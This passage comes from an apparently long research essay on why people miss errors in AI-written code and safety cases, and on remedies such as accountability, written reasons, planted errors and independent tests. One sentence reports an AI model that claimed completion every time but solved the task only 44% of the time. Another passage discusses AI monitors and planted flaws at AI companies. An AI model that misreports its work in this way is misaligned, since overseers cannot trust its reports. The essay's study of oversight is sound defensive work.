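Doing the work may have benefits besides finding mistakes in the document. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases might work partly by leading engineers to understand their system better, which might not happen if the process were automated. If an AI writes the safety case for the coding agent, the engineer may never ask where the agent's error reports go. An engineer writing the case might ask, discover that the reports are public, and fix the problem before a reviewer sees the document.

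## Does holding people accountable make them check more carefully?

An organization can hold people accountable for work that an AI has already done, even though it can't make them put effort into doing it. People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their judgment or conduct to someone else. This differs from responsibility, which Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) describe in *Check the box!* as the duty to complete a task. A programmer can be responsible for a payment function without expecting anyone to ask about it. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, people who used an AI assistant felt less responsible for the work. If feeling less responsible makes people check AI work less, expecting questions about it might give them another reason to check.

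### When accountability improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how accountability affects judgments and choices. They concluded that it improves thinking mainly when people learn, before committing to an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves, when they don't know what their audience thinks, and when they expect questions about how they reached their judgment, not only about whether it turned out well.

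People who know what their boss thinks can simply agree. Hiding the audience's views makes them anticipate objections from several directions, which gives them a reason to look for weaknesses in their own thinking. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must also respect the audience. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

Timing matters because people asked to explain a choice they have already committed to can respond by defending it. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites research in which accountability made people more defensive and more committed to a choice they had already put resources into. If a programmer tells the team that a function is ready and a manager then asks why it rounds each payment, the programmer may think hard, but mostly to justify the rounding.

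This suggests that accountability could work better for requesters who have put in little effort. Someone who spent a day writing a function has made many decisions they might want to defend before anyone asks about them. If they got it from an AI a minute ago, they could still be asked to explain their checking before they have much to defend. Once they submit the function under their own name, they have something to defend too. This is a guess, because experiments that vary both effort and accountability are hard to find.

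### Judging the process or the outcome

Holding people accountable only for outcomes can reward luck. Suppose that 5% of AI-written functions have a serious fault and that a careful check finds 60% of those faults. A programmer who checks carefully then ships a fault in 2% of functions, compared with 5% for one who never checks. After 20 functions, the careful programmer has a 67% chance of a clean record and the other has a 36% chance, so a manager who looks only at the record will often fail to tell them apart.

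People can also manipulate outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. A programmer held accountable for the number of bugs found after release could argue that some were changes to the requirements.

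But people who are judged on their process may put their effort into looking rigorous. A requester who has to list the tests they ran may choose tests that look good on the list. Tetlock and Mellers therefore see a case for judging both process and outcomes, so that people have to justify their methods but can't excuse a failure just by documenting it well.

Accountability can also change how readily people object without making them better at finding faults. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which it made people avoid risk and ambiguity rather indiscriminately. Suppose Ana, the hypothetical checker, reviews code in which 10% of functions are faulty. If her manager blames her equally for missed bugs and false objections, her best policy catches 51% of the faulty functions and rejects about 2% of the sound ones. If her manager blames her ten times as much for a missed bug, her best policy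 catches 87% of the faulty functions but rejects 16% of the sound ones. She is no better at telling the two apart, though the extra false objections might be acceptable for software that handles payments.

### Experiments with automated aids

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a simulated flight task in 2000. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias and checked the automated aid's advice more. Accountability for speed might have the opposite effect, since a programmer who has to explain why forty functions are still waiting for approval has a reason to read each one faster.

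In an earlier experiment by Skitka, described in the report for NASA, students who were told nothing about accountability had a lot of room to improve. About 23% of those with an automated aid followed all six of its wrong instructions. On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. The reliable gauges were on the same screen, so a student with a stronger reason to look at them could have avoided the errors without learning anything new.

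In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance on simulated flights, where they could miss problems or follow wrong automated advice. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers' instruction may have added little because pilots already answer to employers, regulators and passengers. The link with felt accountability is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

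The experiment by Kupfer and colleagues comes closer to modern office work. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. They used a dashboard that they believed assessed applicants automatically. For each job, it overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening individual applicants' pages.

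Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. Another group read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information.

| | Basic instructions | Responsibility and expected questions | Warning about errors |
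|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 3.50 | 2.70 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

The message about responsibility led people to say that they had checked because they felt responsible, but it did not significantly increase checking as measured by clicks and time. The warning about errors increased some measures of checking. Neither message significantly improved people's choices, although those who opened more of the detailed pages generally chose better.

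This result is evidence, though not decisive, that simply telling people they are responsible doesn't make them check more carefully. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. For the first job, the data are compatible with the message leading people to open anywhere from about four fewer detailed pages to eight more. Most participants also chose at least four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement.

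The group told to expect questions may not have taken the message seriously either. It came on a printed sheet that did not name anyone who would ask. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that in earlier research the experimenter was present and acted as an authority figure. People often check AI output alone, with no such person watching.

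Wilkins therefore tested accountability without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed no one was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the resources they shared, their own score and the partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or how demanding they found the game. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) appears to report the same experiment. The experiment suggests that the prospect of an interview can change behavior even without supervision, but sharing resources with a machine is very different from looking for its mistakes.

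Researchers are only beginning to test this with newer AI tools. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned to assign accountability at random and see whether people still followed advice selectively when it matched their stereotypes. Another experiment, registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, separately varies how much people trust an AI forecasting tool and whether they are accountable for its errors. It will run until December 2027. It is hard to find published experiments that vary only accountability and count how many planted mistakes people catch in a current AI model's work.

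### Having to explain and being paid to be right

Performance pay and accountability both give people a reason to avoid mistakes, but only accountability requires them to explain how they reached an answer. Someone paid a bonus for a correct answer can accept the AI's answer without reading it and still earn the bonus if it is right. People who expect questions about their method can't rely as much on the AI happening to be right.

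The evidence on paying people for accuracy is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people solved mazes with an AI's help and overrelied on it less often when they could earn a bonus for correct solutions. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a small bonus had no consistent effect on how well people checked figures from company reports. Neither result shows what would happen if people had to explain their checks, because an employee who ignores a few pence might still not want to look careless to a colleague. Researchers could compare the effects of pay and having to explain by paying some participants for accuracy, telling others to expect questions about their method, and doing both for a third group.

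### Three messages to a requester

Imagine that a requester receives an AI-written payment function with one of three messages:

- "You are responsible for this."
- "You will have to explain how you checked it."
- "The AI wrote this; please approve."

People who are told "You are responsible for this" learn that they will take the blame, but not whether anyone will question them. Kupfer and colleagues tested something similar, but they combined it with the prospect of questions about the decision, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment supports making people accountable for accuracy, which is more specific than giving them general responsibility.

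The request for an explanation best matches Lerner and Tetlock's conditions because it arrives before the requester commits and concerns the process. If the requester doesn't know which parts of the function a colleague will ask about, they also have a reason to understand all of it. This message seems the most likely to help, although there appears to be no direct test of it on requesters. A requester might still prepare a convincing account of a superficial check.

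The wording "Please approve" makes clear which answer the sender wants. On Tetlock's account, knowing this removes much of the pressure to think critically, because agreeing is the easy way to satisfy the sender. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in similar requests, but the company did not compare different wordings, so its results can't show that the wording caused the approvals.

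Only the third message mentions the AI, and that mention can itself change how people check. A fair test would add the same statement about the AI to all three messages. Some participants would see their message only after approving the work. If Lerner and Tetlock are right, those participants should defend their approval more and find fewer of the mistakes they missed.

### Who counts as the author?

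In the discussions studied by Baltes and colleagues, developers widely agreed that whoever submits AI-written code is fully answerable for it ("It's not AI's code, it's my code"). Some organizations have made this a formal rule, and one policy quoted there forbids shifting responsibility to the AI. Some developers also proposed that submitters review their own changes first, or walk colleagues through them in a live meeting. A submitter who knows about the meeting in advance is in much the same position as one who receives the second message.

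Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems and addresses automation bias. Under the 2021 proposal for the act, as Kupfer and colleagues describe it, a person would have to examine each case and be able to override the AI's recommendation. EU data protection law also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Kupfer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that passive approval by a person is not enough to satisfy that law. However, the recruiter who asks an AI to rank applicants may also be the one who checks the ranking.

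Nuclear quality rules put more weight on the reviewer's independence. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) propose rules for AI-written code based on NQA-1, a quality standard for the American nuclear industry. They work at Idaho National Laboratory, whose quality plan for its simulation software requires an independent human reviewer to verify the code. Under their proposal, an AI agent cannot replace that reviewer, even if it is designed to look for flaws. Developers must also record how they used AI and keep a readable log of their exchanges with it, so the reviewer can see what they asked for.

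When AI writes code, it is unclear who counts as the author under any rule that requires someone other than the author to verify the work. If the requester is the author, another person must verify the code, but if the AI is, the requester might qualify as the independent verifier, and code that once needed two people would need only one. Bhave and colleagues avoid this by treating the human developer as the author, with full accountability for the code.

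It is safer to count the person who requested AI-written code as its author, even if they wrote only two sentences. They usually want the code merged, and if they wrongly told the AI to round each payment, they will probably approve the result. There is some case for treating them as independent, since they didn't write the code and may have put in too little effort to grow fond of it.

A second person does not guarantee a better check, though. In another flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues describe, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Each crew member may assume that the other is watching. Similarly, a requester may check code less carefully if they know a reviewer will look at it, while the reviewer may assume that the requester has already tested it. Asking each of them to explain a different part of the check would make it harder for them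 to rely on each other in this way.

### Blame without the ability to check

Requiring a signature can give an organization someone to blame without making mistakes less likely. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". When an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green argues that people often can't provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms require of them, and that the promise of this oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable.

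Workers can be held accountable for AI output they didn't request. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes employees who have to defend AI-generated decisions that they did not make and often don't fully understand. Because they become accountable after the decision, Lerner and Tetlock would expect them to defend it instead of questioning it.

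Signing off on work also doesn't give people the knowledge they need to check it. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed emissions figures that broke the rules, and threatening to blame them would not have taught them those rules. Relying on AI may weaken people's ability to check as well. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research in which people relied more over time on AI systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the AI was wrong.

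Defenders of accountability can reply that many missed mistakes are easy to find. Bhave and colleagues cite an analysis of papers accepted to a major AI conference in 2025, which found more than 100 invented references in 53 papers. The authors could have found these errors by looking up the references. But putting their names on the papers did not prevent the errors, even with several reviewers reading each one. The authors might have checked more carefully if they had expected a colleague to pick three references and ask what was in them.

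Whether blame is fair depends partly on what the person could have checked. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without consulting readily available evidence against it from people who follow it despite knowing of such evidence. It argues that ignoring available evidence is plausibly a form of negligence. That description fits an author who never looked up a reference, but not a reviewer whose only information about the code came from the AI that wrote it.

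Some proposals try to make people both more accountable and better able to check. The tianpan.co blog post *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends recording who approved each important AI action and showing that person how confident the AI was. Approvers can use a low confidence score to decide where to look, but they are also easier to blame if they approve the action anyway. The score helps them very little if they have no time to investigate.

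Accountability is therefore most defensible when the person who signs can refuse, and has the time and information to decide whether to. A reviewer who needs an hour for each function can check eight in a working day. If a manager demands forty signatures that day, at least 32 will be given without a proper check, however much the reviewer fears being blamed. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace automation bias to users, technical design and organizations, and it is the organization that decides how many functions each reviewer gets. The manager who sets that number could be required to explain, before the work begins, how one person is supposed to check them all.

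## Which changes to the review process help people catch errors?

If one person has to check forty functions in a day, a manager might change the review process instead of asking that person to try harder. The right change depends on why people miss errors. A page about rounding may help a reviewer who doesn't know how a function should round payments, but it won't help one who stopped reading after the thirtieth approval and may need a break.

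Changes to the review process can make people do some of the thinking that the AI did for them, keep them alert when errors are rare, or make each check easier. Much of the evidence comes from quizzes and short writing tasks, because researchers have tested few of these changes on AI-written code or safety cases.

### Thinking before accepting the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think for themselves before they can accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early, often-cited experiment on it. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

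The study tested three forcing steps. People had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI's suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| AI's suggestion and explanation after a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

Forcing steps improved people's answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one, so they may have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking a button, which suggests the pause mattered more than forming one's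 own answer.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. None of these groups was significantly more accurate, or significantly less likely to accept faulty work, than a control group that did neither.

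The paper recommends asking about assumptions because the group asked about them did better than the group that considered changes to the steps. But in an adjusted analysis, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, even though the people who answered them accepted the most faulty work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

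People who commit to an answer first can also be slow to give it up. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they kept it 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right. This reluctance to switch may be acceptable in reviewing a safety case, where missing a hazard could do far more harm than an unnecessary objection, but for routine code, the time wasted on such objections could outweigh the benefit.

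### Giving reasons in writing

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) got a better result in *Think Before You Accept* by asking people to explain their decisions. Students in a data science course wrote a short proposal, then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed, including one that recommended an invented theory with fictitious references. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason.

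| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions rejected (H) | 35% | 59% |
| Sound suggestions rejected (F) | 19% | 14% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from group averages, but they suggest that writing reasons mainly made students better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, rather than just more suspicious.

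The students still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, often with reasons as thin as "worth adding". Some gave the same reason for every rejection. Giving reasons also raised the median time from about two minutes to about five among students who didn't simply accept everything. Someone with forty approvals a day might soon start pasting in stock phrases.

A more specific question makes that harder. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) suggests asking the reviewer for a claim that someone can check, instead of asking whether they looked at the change. For the payment function, the question could be "Which test shows that the function rounds only the total?" Jarmak also suggests saving such questions for moments when people tend to accept code quickly. Barke and colleagues studied 20 programmers and found that they did this mostly when they thought they already knew what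 the code should do.

A review process should not require extra work only from people who object, because that made people object less in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Tao and colleagues required students to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so students could not avoid the writing by accepting.

### Drafting first and rewriting the critical part

Writing a draft takes more thought than picking an answer, and it gives people something to compare with the AI's version. In the essay experiment by Su and colleagues, drafting first shortened people's checking by about as much time as the drafting took, but it didn't help them catch more flawed passages.

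Writing a full draft of a function could take a requester as much time as using the AI saved. They can instead write only the part where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the ten lines that round and add the payments, without looking at the AI's version. They then run both versions of that part on a thousand made-up payments and investigate every difference.

Experiments on this remedy are hard to find. A study by Oertel and colleagues supports it indirectly, since people found more planted errors in code they had written than in code they had made with an AI. But a requester who wrongly believes that the function should round each payment would write the same bug as the AI, so comparing the two versions would not reveal it.

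Writing longer prompts might also make people think harder about what they want. Longer prompts increased feelings of ownership in Joshi and Vogel's experiments, but that isn't evidence that they would help people find more errors.

### Planted errors

Weapons are so rare in luggage that airport screeners could go a long time without seeing one. Many airports therefore project recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs onto some images of real bags, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The planted images are meant to improve detection, and they also show which screeners miss too many threats.

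A software team could add functions with known faults to a reviewer's queue, record which ones the reviewer catches, and remove them all before anyone merges them. Suppose 18 of 900 functions have a real fault, a prevalence of 2%. Adding 80 faulty functions raises it to 10%. Suppose also that missed faults and false objections are equally bad, and that Ana, the hypothetical checker, uses the best threshold for each prevalence. She would flag 22% of faulty functions at 2% and 51% at 10%, so she would catch about nine of the 18 real faults instead of four. But she would also read 80 more functions and raise about 16 false objections instead of two.

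Real reviewers may not adjust this much. They might also learn to recognize the planted faults without getting better at finding real ones.

Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors has an estimated detection rate of 60%. If the same reviewer finds nine real errors, the work probably contained about 15, and the reviewer missed about six.

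The estimate is valid only if real faults are as hard to find as planted ones. If the reviewer finds only 30% of real faults, there were about 30, and 21 got through. Twenty planted faults are also a small sample, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. Similarly, a misspelled variable name would be a poor substitute for a rounding bug.

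*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents at the companies that develop them. AI monitors do most of the reviewing at these companies, so a flaw can get through because no person ever sees it. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Planting flaws would let the companies measure the share that both the monitors and the people miss. If the monitors sent 70% of the flaws to people and people recognized 60% of those, the process would catch 42%.

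Researchers have tested some of the companies' monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues say no one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. They add that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in everyday work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

### Shorter sessions, smaller batches and filters

There is good evidence that regular breaks help people with continuous monitoring. In Mackworth's clock test, people recovered fully after half an hour's rest. The evidence is weaker for code review, where the code stays on the screen while someone reads it. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but session length may not have been the cause.

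Rotating reviewers could relieve boredom, but each new reviewer has to learn the code first. People check familiar code faster and more successfully, so if a team rotates often, the loss of familiarity could outweigh the gain in alertness. Two people who both know the code could take turns without this loss.

Breaking a batch into separate decisions may not be enough to make people consider each one. Tao and colleagues let a third group of 62 students accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who also had to give reasons.

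Smaller batches could help more by giving people enough time for each item. Jarmak cites pathology research by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, but not more frequent. A forcing step is unlikely to help much if the reviewer still has too little time to check each item.

An automated filter can give reviewers fewer functions to check and raise the share that are faulty. Suppose it passes on 80% of faulty functions and 10% of sound ones. If 20 out of 1,000 functions are faulty, reviewers would receive 16 faulty functions and 98 sound ones, so the prevalence of faulty functions would rise from 2% to 14%. Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending people selected cases, instead of having them check everything, raised detection of misbehaving AI agents by about 15%.

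People would never see the four faulty functions that the filter misses, so Jarmak recommends that they also check a sample of the work it didn't flag.

### Explanations that make checking easier

A check that takes an hour isn't worth doing if it saves only 29 minutes of repairs on average, but it becomes worthwhile if better evidence lets the reviewer finish it in 20 minutes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why people overrely on AI. *AI Watchdog* reports that in their five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Suppose an AI draws its route through a large maze. Checking whether the line crosses a wall takes seconds, while solving the maze takes minutes. In a tiny maze, the line saves almost no time, and following a page of written directions might take longer than solving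 the maze.

Explanations that people can't easily check may only make the AI more persuasive. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Lumbroso also recommends that an AI agent's report list what the agent did not verify, which would show a reviewer where to start.

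*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that provides citations. Reviewers used it on court cases that a party can win because the other side didn't respond, and decided whether each case met the legal requirements. With the assistant, their average accuracy rose by 6.0%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The study compared them with people who had no AI, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the citations.

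### Tests, proofs and smaller changes

A test can check a function in seconds. For three payments of $10.004, rounding each payment first gives a total of $30.00, while rounding only the total gives $30.01. A requester who knows the total should be $30.01 can catch a function that rounds too early without reading the code.

Tests are most useful when someone other than the agent chooses them. If the agent misunderstood the rounding rule, it may well write tests that treat $30.00 as correct. In an evaluation Jarmak describes, one model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the task only 44% of the time.

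A machine-checked proof covers every case its stated claim covers, not just the examples someone thought of. Machine checking can also verify work that is too long for anyone to read. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years to read everything the agents wrote.

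People still have to check that the proof is about the right claim. A proof that the function rounds each payment correctly would be valid even though the function still had the bug. The main effort in this remedy is therefore writing down exactly what the function should do, which requires the thinking that people skip when they write a two-sentence prompt.

Limiting the size of changes makes each review shorter. This should help if people struggle with large or complex changes, as the survey by Wu and colleagues and the experiment by Singh and colleagues suggest. But direct tests of such limits on AI-written code are hard to find, and a limit could make some errors harder to catch. If an agent splits a 1,000-line change into ten pieces, the reviewer has to give ten approvals instead of one, and could miss an error that involves several pieces. For example, one piece might round each payment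 and another might add up the rounded amounts, so the total could be wrong even if each piece looks fine alone.

### Longer answers and displayed reasoning

Having an AI write more about its answer doesn't necessarily help people check it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people whether an AI's answers to 15 reasoning problems were correct. Seven of the answers contained a planted error. People recognized an estimated 54% of the wrong answers when the text was of medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long.

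This is weak evidence that medium-length answers help people catch errors. The researchers sorted the answers into three lengths afterwards, so each length had only two or three wrong answers on average, and some may have been easier to catch for reasons other than length. The longest answer had 150 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviewing a 30-page report.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested the step-by-step reasoning that some AI models display. In the study, 559 people worked on ten logic problems with an AI that answered five correctly.

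| | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Average time for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 43 minutes |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 6.11 | 8.07 | 59 minutes |
| Full reasoning, then the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 51 minutes |

The summary made people trust the AI more but did not help them solve more problems. People who saw the full reasoning did worst, scoring only slightly better than if they had copied every answer. The full reasoning also came from a different model, and people had to click a button to see that model's answer, so length may not be the reason they did worst.

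The experiment measured how many problems people solved rather than how many errors they found, although they had to reject some wrong answers to score above five. Displayed reasoning could be more useful to a specialist who knows which step to check.

Showing people more than one answer has a similar limit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to hard questions. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but they made no significant gain on questions the AI got wrong.

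### Labels and brief training

Labels are easy to add, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they make people check more closely. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, all the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, and those who gave no reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Because every group saw the note, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Brief training has a similar weakness, because people can know that AI makes mistakes without recognizing a particular mistake. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had them solve math puzzles with its recommendations, half of which were wrong. The text did not make students less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but it led them to ignore more of the correct ones. Longer training in a subject might help more. For example, a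 reviewer who learns how currencies round can recognize a rounding bug in code written by a person or an AI.

Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than training about common errors did. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues' finding that asking for reasons produced a better result.

### A second reviewer

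If two reviewers each find 60% of faults independently, together they find 84%. They will find fewer if the same faults are hard for both. For example, if half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, each still finds 60% overall, but together they find 75%.

Reviewers can miss even more errors when they rely on each other. If this lowers each reviewer's detection rate to 35%, together they find about 58% of errors, slightly less than one careful reviewer would. If both recorded their objections before seeing each other's comments, the team could tell who had found what. Planting errors could reveal whether either reviewer had become careless.

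Berger and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would be if a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person decided only when they disagreed. Across ten existing datasets, this process was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

But this method was about 12 points less accurate in cases where the AI was wrong. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody else checks the answer. When the first person disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time. The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It suits work where all mistakes are about equally serious, but not a search for rare and harmful AI errors. The calculation also combined answers that people had given separately, so it couldn't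 test how two reviewers behave when they know about each other.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cause addressed | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Accepting without thinking | Mixed; forcing steps helped in 2021 but often failed in later tests | People may reject good advice |
| Giving a reason for each decision | Accepting without thinking | Moderate; one randomized experiment with a large effect | More than twice the time |
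| Drafting first | Lack of knowledge | Weak; faster checking but no more errors found | Time spent on the draft |
| Rewriting the critical part | Lack of knowledge | Indirect | Some of the time the AI saved |
| Planted errors | Rare errors | Long used in airports; little tested on AI work | Extra items to check |
| Breaks and shorter sessions | Fatigue and boredom | Good for continuous monitoring, weak for code | More staff time |
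| Rotation | Fatigue and boredom | Indirect | Lost familiarity with the code |
| Independent tests and machine-checked proofs | Costly checks | Strong for the stated requirement, none if it is wrong | Working out the requirement |
| Evidence that people can trace | Costly checks | Moderate | Preparing and opening the sources |
| Limits on change size | Costly checks | Indirect | More approvals; faults split between changes |
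| Longer answers or full reasoning | Lack of information | No clear benefit | Reading time and misplaced trust |
| AI labels and brief training | Too much trust in AI | Mixed for labels, discouraging for brief training | People may reject sound work |
| Second reviewer | One person's oversights | Mixed | Another person's time; each may rely on the other |
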